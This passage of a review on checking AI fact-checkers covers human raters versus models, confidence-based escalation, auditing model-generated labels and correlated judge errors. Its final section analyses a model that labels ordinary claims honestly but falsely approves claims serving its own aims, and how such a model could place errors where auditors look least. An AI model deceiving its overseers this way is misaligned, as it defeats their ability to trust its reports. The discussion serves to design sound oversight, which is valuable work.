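*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) is an apparent exception. It found no significant effect of explanations on how often 208 crowd workers accepted an AI's verdict. Participants could open the evidence with a click, and 64% of them read both documents for every claim. But all participants, including those who got no explanations, saw the AI's verdict and its certainty. Adding an explanation to a verdict may therefore do little further harm when the evidence is at hand, but the experiment doesn't show that the verdict itself is harmless. Participants accepted 35.7% of the incorrect verdicts.

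### Practice reduced the benefit

To get enough ratings for a majority vote, Jain and colleagues ran another round with search results and quoted evidence. The majority was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, or about 237. Adding the AI's 1,513 correct answers gives 1,750 out of 1,918, or 91.2%, close to the reported 91.3%.

This is two points better than the combination with unassisted raters, but the evidence may not account for all of the improvement. The round was open to people who had taken part in the earlier experiments, which meant that many of the raters had already practised. Jain and colleagues mention this as a possible reason for the high accuracy.

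A later round shows how much practice can matter. Single raters without assistance were now right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1%, and their majority vote was right on 85.8%. Combining this majority with the AI at the same threshold gave 90.3%, which implies that the unassisted majority was now right on about 78% of the low-confidence sentences. When raters were given search results and evidence, the combination reached 90.5%, so this assistance now made almost no difference. Showing raters the AI's full output, with its reasoning, verdict and confidence, now lowered the accuracy of single raters on the low-confidence sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

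Assistance that helps beginners may therefore be useless or harmful to them a few months later. Dividing the sentences by the AI's confidence remained worthwhile in every round, because even practised raters were less accurate than the AI overall but more accurate on the sentences where its confidence was low.

### How far the conclusions hold

The comparison depends on labels from people. In the talk *Scalable Oversight*, Bridgers calls the design a sandwich because the AI is better at fact-checking than the raters but worse than the experts. Researchers can use this design to measure how much the raters improve, as long as the experts are in fact better than the AI.

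The low-confidence sentences are a likely place for any mistakes in the gold labels. The human majority leads the AI there by about 30 correct answers. Correcting a label that wrongly matched the majority's answer instead of the AI's would take one correct answer from the majority and give one to the AI, reducing the lead by two. So 15 such labels, about 5% of the 280, could explain the whole lead. That would require nearly all the mistakes to favour the majority, and Jain and colleagues found the labels very accurate when they reviewed some of them. But three trained people and five untrained ones might well believe the same false thing, so independent records for these 280 sentences would be more useful than a larger study with the same kind of labels.

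The scoring rules also put the crowd at some disadvantage. Raters could answer that they were unable to assess a sentence confidently, which always counted as an error, while the AI answered only "accurate" or "inaccurate". Some of the raters' improvement with practice may have come from learning to use the rating scale rather than from better fact-checking.

Jain and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the threshold using the same sentences on which they report the result. They tried many thresholds and picked one of the best, so its performance will have been partly luck. Luck probably doesn't explain all of the improvement, since the combination beat the AI over a range of thresholds below 0.74. But the same rule would likely score a little below 89.3% on new sentences, and the reported significance tests don't account for how the threshold was chosen.

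The raters were general online workers, not professional fact-checkers. Professionals would probably do better on the low-confidence sentences and might also beat the AI on some of the others, so the study can't show where to set the threshold for them. The AI rater, Gemini 1.5 Pro, dates from 2024, and crowd workers might not beat a stronger model on any group of sentences. *Sampura Research: Human-AI Complementarity for Alignment* predicts instead that people will have complementary strengths for many years. It was written by former Google DeepMind researchers who founded Sampura Research, a non-profit that builds judges combining people and AI. Their prediction may be right, but a tester has to check it again for each new model.

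Doing so will become harder. Jain and colleagues warn that realistic studies of this kind depend on gold labels from experts, which will be increasingly difficult to collect as AI improves. If nobody can distinguish the quality of the AI's ratings from that of the experts', they write, researchers may need new ways to get gold labels. For checkable facts, the hidden claims and independent records described earlier are such methods. For questions whose answers can't be checked independently, there may be no way to find out which ones people should decide.

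### Accepting confident verdicts and escalating the rest

Another model, instead of a human, can judge the uncertain cases. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) studies a cheap commercial model called JEV, which returns a probability for each permitted answer and no text. If the highest probability reaches a threshold, JEV's verdict stands. Otherwise GPT-6 Astra, a much more expensive reasoning model from OpenAI, judges the case without seeing JEV's answer.

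They chose a threshold of 0.9 on 96 pairs of chatbot answers, where the task was to pick the better or correct answer, and then tested it on 1,610 new pairs. The combination escalated 31.5% of the new pairs to GPT-6, including 85% of those JEV got wrong. It was right on 93.4% of the pairs at 41% of the cost of using GPT-6 alone, which was right on 92.5%. The combination could beat GPT-6, the stronger model, because JEV was right on some pairs that GPT-6 got wrong and tended to be confident about those.

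Confidence was no help when the models had to find hallucinations in 200 general answers without reference text. JEV and two GPT models matched the human labels only 54% to 56% of the time, although their average confidence was between 0.91 and 0.96. JEV was no more confident when it was right than when it was wrong. Some of the labels may have been wrong, but a tester shouldn't assume that because confidence is a useful guide when a model has evidence, it is also useful when the model answers from memory. JEV's confidence was also less reliable when the wrong answer in a pair was more elaborately written than the right one.

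Escalating a claim to a second judge cannot correct an error that both judges make. On one difficult set of 350 pairs, JEV got 75 wrong and GPT-6 got 15 of the same pairs wrong, so sending those 15 to GPT-6 could not correct them. Escalating to people has the same limit when they share the model's misconceptions.

Escalation can also add work without preventing any errors. In *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation*, Yang (2026) tested a fact-checking agent that could answer "uncertain". It declined to judge six of 95 claims and got 87 of the other 89 right (97.8%). The same underlying model with an ordinary web search answered all 95 and got 93 right (97.9%). Both made two mistakes, but the agent left six claims for someone else to check. Ninety-five claims are too few to rank the two systems, but the comparison shows why high accuracy on the answered claims doesn't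 by itself justify escalating the rest.

Other systems measure confidence differently. In *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026), one model defends an answer by breaking it into checkable parts while another challenges it. The system treats an answer as confident if the challenger accepts it without revision. This happened on 77% of questions, and 84.2% of those answers were correct. In *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026), the model investigates further when its confidence is low, which is worth trying before a person checks the claim.

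### Choosing a threshold on one sample and testing it on another

A tester who wants 90% accuracy can safely accept every answer with a confidence of at least 0.9 only if the confidence is calibrated on the claims in question. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) compares this shortcut with thresholds set on 500 labelled items, over 1,000 random splits of the data, and finds that assuming perfect calibration has clear limits. But its target is agreement with people, not accuracy.

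The safer procedure starts with two random samples of claims whose answers are known. The tester records the model's verdict, its confidence and the human verdict for every claim, and then

1. calculates on the first sample how accurate the combination would be at each possible threshold;
2. chooses a threshold by a rule fixed in advance;
3. applies that threshold, unchanged, to the second sample and reports the accuracy there.

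The rule should allow for chance. Li and colleagues give each item a score *d* of 1 if the combination is right and the stronger judge alone is wrong, −1 in the opposite case, and 0 otherwise. They then calculate a cautious estimate of the average difference:

lower bound = mean of *d* − 1.645 × *s* ÷ √*n*

*s* is the standard deviation of the scores and *n* is the number of items. They choose the threshold that escalates the fewest cases among those whose lower bound is at least −2 percentage points.

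In one of their samples of 100 pairs, a threshold of 0.9 lost exactly two points compared with GPT-6 alone, the most the rule allows. But the lower bound on the difference, which allows for chance, was −4.3 points, so the rule gave 0.95 instead. In simulations, choosing by the average alone gave a threshold that lost more than two points on the remaining data 40% to 50% of the time. Choosing by the lower bound, with about 100 labels, did so about 5% of the time.

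When people are the fallback and the model is better overall, the combination has to beat the model alone, so the lower bound of the gain in accuracy should be above zero. Suppose that at some threshold, on a sample of 300 claims, people correct 14 of the model's mistakes and introduce five new ones. The gain is 9 ÷ 300 = 3 points, with a lower bound of about 0.6 points, so the threshold passes. If people corrected only 11 mistakes and introduced five, the gain would be two points but the lower bound would be slightly below zero, and the tester would have no good evidence that using people helps. A threshold that passes still needs to be checked on the second sample, because it may have passed by luck.

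Different kinds of claims may need different thresholds. Li and colleagues used another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as the stronger judge and set the threshold by the average alone, which gave 0.7 on a mixed sample of 96 pairs. On new pairs, the combination was 0.8 points more accurate than GPT-5.6 on the easier set but 4.8 points less accurate on the harder one, which had supplied only 32 of the 96. For a final test on two new sets, they therefore used 100 labelled pairs from each and the lower-bound rule, which gave thresholds of 0.95 and 0.99. On the remaining 570 pairs, the combination matched GPT-6 alone at 90.2% accuracy, while JEV alone reached only 76.1%. But the combination escalated 74% of the pairs and saved only a quarter of the cost.

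## Using the model's answers as labels, and checking them afterwards

Once tests have shown that a model is more accurate than people at judging some kind of claim, developers can use its answers on such claims as ground truth to score other models, train new ones, or correct earlier human labels. But a model that is right on 95% of claims still mislabels 5,000 in every 100,000, and how much harm these errors do depends on how the labels are used.

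### What a wrong label does

Suppose the labelling model wrongly answers that the Pelješac peninsula had no roads before 1946. If a tester scores with its labels, a newer model that correctly mentions the old French road loses a point, and an older model that repeats the mistake gains one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* shows this pattern on multiple-choice questions, using the best model from each of several developers as the judge. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same developer, and understated the accuracy of better ones. A tester who later finds the wrong label can correct the scores by rescoring the saved answers.

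Once a model has been trained on a wrong label, correcting the label doesn't remove the error from the model. *Residual-as-Teacher* (2026) explains that a student model trained on a teacher model's answers benefits when the teacher has filtered out random noise, but inherits the teacher's systematic errors. *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) reports both effects in particle physics, where small models learned from larger ones to classify the sprays of particles produced by collisions. In all 30 pairs of teacher and student, the student repeated more of its teacher's mistakes than the same student trained without a teacher. But learning from the teacher removed many more mistakes than it added. Imperfect labels can therefore be worth training on if the teacher is better than the alternative on the cases that matter.

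A student model doesn't always learn its teacher's errors. *ErrOPD* (2026) studies training in which the student produces answers and the teacher gives feedback on them. Qwen3-based students that already made a particular error in at least 0.11% of their answers came to make it at least half as often as the teacher within 42 training steps. A student that didn't already make the error didn't learn it. A random check of 300 answers would miss an error that occurs in 0.11% of answers about 72% of the time.

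Developers also train models by rewarding answers that match a label. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) distinguishes random labelling errors, which a model can't learn to exploit, from systematic errors that it can exploit, such as passing any answer with a certain keyword or format. This distinction may partly explain why two papers have such different titles. The controlled experiments in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) draw new random errors each time a question comes up, which the paper acknowledges doesn't represent persistent blind spots. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) studies wrong answers in the training data and points out that real errors are often systematic. When a model with a misconception provides the labels, its errors are closer to systematic ones, because it will tend to repeat the mistake whenever the subject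 comes up.

A model used to correct human labels can replace a right label with a wrong one. Huang and colleagues' first AI agent was more accurate than the specialists, but letting it overwrite every label it disputed would have given an accuracy of 72.7% on their hidden claims. The specialists reached 80.4% by weighing the evidence in each dispute. So even a more accurate model shouldn't overwrite labels automatically if someone can compare the evidence. Developers should also keep the old label and the reasons for it, so that they can reverse a bad correction.

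### Correcting a score with a small audit

For scoring, a tester doesn't need perfect labels. It is enough to know how far the labels are off on average, which an audit of a random sample can estimate. *Prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines a large set of model labels with a small set of true ones:

estimate = share passed by the labels in the large set + (share truly correct in the audit − share passed by the labels in the audit)

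Suppose 90% of a model's 10,000 answers are labelled correct. The tester draws another 200 answers at random from the same source and determines whether each is correct. Of these, 91% are labelled correct, but only 86% really are correct. The labels therefore overstate accuracy by about five points, and the corrected estimate for the 10,000 answers is 90 + (86 − 91) = 85%.

How precise this is depends on the individual mistakes. Say the labels wrongly pass 7% of the audited answers and wrongly fail 2%. In the correction, each wrong pass counts as −1, each wrong fail as +1 and every other answer as 0. These numbers have a mean of −0.05 and a variance of 0.07 + 0.02 − 0.05² = 0.0875. The standard error of the estimate is

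√(0.0875 ÷ 200 + 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 10,000) = 0.021

or about 2.1 percentage points. The audit alone would give 86% with a standard error of √(0.86 × 0.14 ÷ 200), or about 2.5 points. To reach 2.1 points without the labels, the tester would have to audit about 270 answers instead of 200.

The uncorrected labels have a standard error of only 0.3 points, so a tester who trusted them would report 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of 89.4% to 90.6%. The corrected interval is much wider, at about 81% to 89%. Labelling a million more answers with the model would hardly narrow the corrected interval, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the audit.

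Dorner and colleagues describe a refinement that takes a weighted average of the corrected estimate and the audit's own result. With the best weights, this average never does worse than the audit alone, whereas the corrected estimate by itself can if the labels are poor. In the example, the corrected estimate gets a weight of about 69%, and the average is 85.3% with a standard error of 2.0 points, as precise as auditing about 300 answers.

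The correction works whatever caused the labels' mistakes, but the audited answers must be a random sample and the auditors must judge them correctly. If the auditors share some of the model's misconceptions and miss a third of the wrong passes, the estimate will be about 2.3 points too high.

A tester can also correct the score using the labels' error rates, as in the earlier formula for a fallible umpire. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives conditions under which methods like prediction-powered inference are more precise than this correction. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the error rates and the score together, but restricts the rates to a range that is plausible given the audit. This lowered the average squared error by up to about 9% compared with similar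 methods, and by up to about 30% when the method treated answers with different levels of judge confidence separately. The gains were largest when there were few human labels, so the method suits a tester who can do only a small audit, though it introduces some bias if the range is wrong.

The same audit shows why labels that are good enough for scoring may be poor for training. They are right about 91% of the answers, but they pass half of the wrong ones (7 of every 14). *Checking the Checkers* shows that random errors multiply the training signal by 1 minus the share of wrong answers passed minus the share of right answers failed. Here that is 1 − 0.50 − 0.02 = 0.48, less than half the signal from perfect labels. If the errors are systematic, the model may also learn particular wrong answers.

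### How much checking the labels can save

Dorner and colleagues prove a limit on these savings. If grades based on model labels are correct no more often than the answers being graded, no unbiased method can reduce the number of true labels needed by more than half, however many model labels it uses. The share saved is at most the squared correlation between the label-based grades and the true grades, which they show can't exceed one half under this condition.

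For example, suppose a model gets 5% of its answers wrong, and the labels mark all of these as wrong, along with another 5% that are right. The labels then grade 95% of the answers correctly and can save up to 47% of the audit, because the tester knows that every error is among the answers marked wrong. Labels that mark every answer as right also grade 95% correctly but save nothing, so a high rate of correct grades doesn't guarantee any saving.

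The limit applies whenever the strongest model labels the answers of an equally strong model or a successor. Suppose the old model is right on 90% of true-or-false claims and its successor on 95%. If their errors are independent, the old model's labels can reduce the audit by about 25%. If the successor is right wherever the old model is, the labels reduce it by only 0.3%. In that case the old model shares all of the successor's mistakes, so its labels mark all of the successor's wrong answers as right, and the only answers they mark as wrong are right. The limit doesn't apply in the worked example above, because the labels are more accurate than the model they score, but they still reduce the audit by only about a third.

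Dorner and colleagues calculated the largest possible savings on real data. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, leading models of 2024 acting as judges could save less than half the true labels, except when they graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, where experts compare chatbots' answers, GPT-4's verdicts could save nearly half for some models, but never half. Using a judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no grades helped a little. With Llama 3.1 405B as the judge, the saving slightly exceeded half for a model five points less accurate, but stayed below half for the stronger Claude 3.5. The models are old, but the theorem doesn't depend on which models a tester uses.

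Greater savings are possible when the model being scored is weaker than the judge. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could reduce the number of true labels needed by up to three quarters. Judging an answer can also be much easier than producing one, as with proofs, but this helps little when both models answer the same true-or-false question. Sampling different groups of answers at different rates can also get around the limit, although Dorner and colleagues found that this rarely helped much with leading models.

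The same limit applies to human labels when the crowd workers' majority vote is less accurate than the model. A tester still needs claims whose truth someone has established independently.

### Mistakes that the judge and the judged share

If the labelling model and the model it scores both accept a false claim, the label marks the answer as correct and nobody has a reason to look at it again. Gorbett and colleagues calculate how often this happens. If two models accept shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of the false claims, and *r* is the correlation between their errors, the share that both accept is

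*p*₁ × *p*₂ + *r* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Two models with error rates of 10% and 5% on false claims would both misjudge 0.5% of them if their errors were independent, but this could be as high as 5% if the weaker model shared all of the better model's errors. At a correlation of 0.25, about the average that Gorbett and colleagues measured between models' written answers, it would be 2.1%. Reviewing every disagreement would then reveal only 57% of the better model's errors on these claims, compared with 90% if the errors were independent.

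Choosing a judge from another developer may not help, even though its errors are somewhat less correlated with the first model's. When Gorbett and colleagues paired classifiers from different model families rather than the same family, the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% with one kind of classifier, and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with the other. Each classifier's own error rate mattered about as much as the correlation, so a more accurate judge from the same family can be a better choice than a less accurate one from another family.

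Zhou and Lin (2026), in *JuryProbe*, tested a panel of models that checked facts without sources. They altered numbers in true statements based on Wikipedia and showed the altered statements to three small models from different developers. The three models unanimously accepted about 20% of the false statements. Sending only the disagreements for further checking missed all of these. When the same models used a trusted reference to check each statement that the majority had accepted, they accepted none of the false ones.

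That was an easy case, because each reference directly contradicted the altered number. Checking accepted scientific claims with an ordinary keyword search reduced the share of false claims accepted from 21% to about 2%, but it also reduced the share of true claims accepted from 60% to about 30%. Larger models had the same weakness. Without references, a panel of three models, two of them with about 70 billion parameters, unanimously accepted 21 of 190 false scientific claims. Current models should make fewer such mistakes, but a tester who reviews only disagreements will still miss the ones they share.

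### A routine for checking the labels

The main part of any checking routine is therefore a random audit of all the labels, including those on which every judge agrees and those the model gives with high confidence. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) shows why the confident labels need auditing. It repeated difficult science questions 50 times each, and when GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time, that answer was still wrong in 48% of cases. Newer models answer many more of these questions correctly, but repeating an answer still isn't independent evidence for it.

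An audit may sample doubtful labels more heavily, as long as the tester weights each group's error rate by its share of all labels. Suppose the model is highly confident in 90% of its labels, and the tester audits 100 of these and 100 of the rest. If 3% of the first group and 20% of the second are wrong, the overall error rate is 0.9 × 3% + 0.1 × 20% = 4.7%. More than half of the errors are among the confident labels, and a tester who audited only the doubtful ones would miss them. Labels on which a single model disagrees with the others are also worth sampling. For 98.4% of the questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, at least one of the 15 models was right, while their majority vote was right on far fewer.

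The tester should report results separately for each subject, because labels can be reliable in one and nearly useless in another. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured how well a judge separates right answers from wrong ones by subtracting the share of wrong answers it passes from the share of right answers it passes. With Mistral Large as the judge, the difference was 0.40 for one model's mathematics answers and 0.52 for another's. In biology it was only 0.09 for the first model and 0.38 for the second. Separate results require larger audits, though. If 300 audited claims cover six subjects equally, five errors among the 50 claims in one subject are consistent with an error rate from about 4% to 21%. Most testers will have to concentrate their audits on the subjects in which errors do the most harm.

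Each new model scored with the labels also needs its own audit. In the worked example, the labels overstated one model's accuracy by five points. Suppose they also pass 90% of a newer model's answers, but wrongly fail 5% and wrongly pass only 1%. The newer model's true accuracy is 94%, yet a tester who reused the old five-point correction would report 85% and conclude that nothing had improved. In Fiedler's biology data, using one model's error rates to correct both models' scores made the more accurate model look less accurate, with a confidence interval that excluded the true value.

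A change in the claims is another reason to test again. Zhou and Lin started with a kind of false claim that their panel rarely agreed on by mistake, then gradually replaced these claims with other kinds. When claims with altered numbers made up 10% of the false claims, a new test with 95 true and 95 false claims detected the problem in nine of ten trials. At the same 10%, it detected altered names in only three trials and false scientific claims in four. Without a new test, the panel eventually accepted 43% of the false claims with altered numbers. A tester who knows that the claims have changed should test the new kind separately instead of waiting for it to affect the average. The tester should also test again when the labelling model, its prompt or its search tool changes.

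Huang and colleagues have written such rules for their own collection, whose labels change as better agents dispute them through Audit-then-Score. An agent may propose changes only if it does better than the current labels on the hidden known-answer claims. AI agents will settle most disputes, and experts will review the labels again once the changes add up to more than 5% of the verdicts, which means 32 changes for the 621 test claims. Every release has a version number and a list of changes, so researchers can compare scores based on the same labels.

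Some evidence supports letting agents settle disputes. When Huang and colleagues had three agents review one another's verdicts, the review improved accuracy in every pairing, even when the reviewer was the weaker agent. But two of the three agents ran on the same model, GPT-4.1. Also, an error shared by the agent and the existing label never becomes a dispute or counts towards the 5%. The rule sensibly guards against labels drifting towards the agents' tendencies, but the threshold is a matter of judgment, and a collection whose labels have stopped changing still needs random audits.

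Finally, it helps to have human judges label some of the audited claims without seeing the model's answers. The model was chosen because it was more accurate than the judges, and this may stop being true if the claims change or the judges improve with practice.

### A model that misleads only where it matters

A harder objection is that a capable model might answer tests accurately and give false labels only where they serve some aim of its own. For example, it might correctly label thousands of claims about buildings and birds but approve a false claim about its own safety record. Its accuracy on ordinary claims would then be weak evidence that the few labels that matter most are correct.

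Random audits deal with part of this problem. If the tester selects claims only after the model has labelled them, the model can't choose to answer honestly only on the claims that will be audited. The audit also gives a valid estimate of how many labels are wrong, whether the cause is ignorance, carelessness or deception, because the calculation doesn't depend on why errors occur. Audits would probably catch a model that misled people often, and because the claims are checkable, someone can recheck an old label years later.

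But a random audit is poor at finding rare errors. Suppose a model deliberately mislabels 100 of 100,000 claims. An audit of 200 claims has only an 18% chance of including any of the false labels, and the tester would need to audit about 3,000 to have a 95% chance. If all 100 false labels are among 500 claims about the model's developer, a tester who knows to look there can have about a 95% chance by auditing 14 of those claims. The tester should therefore list in advance the subjects on which a false label would do serious harm or benefit the model or its developer, and audit these far more heavily. Where a single false label could be disastrous, someone should check every claim before acting on it.

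A false label doesn't show that the model intended to deceive, because an honest mistake looks the same. Several errors that all favour one side are better evidence of intent, especially if the model gets equally difficult claims right when nothing is at stake.

The auditors also need evidence that the model neither supplied nor selected. A model that can predict what they usually overlook could put its false labels there, and the audit would pass them. Training can produce this behaviour without the model planning it, because a model rewarded for passing audits can learn to exploit the auditors' systematic errors, just as it can learn to exploit faulty labels. Developers should therefore keep some audits, with different auditors and sources, entirely out of training.

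However large the audit is, it can't rule out that the model will behave differently later, when the stakes are higher, because it covers only labels the model has already given. It also checks claims one at a time, so it won't catch a model that misleads people by choosing which true claims to present.
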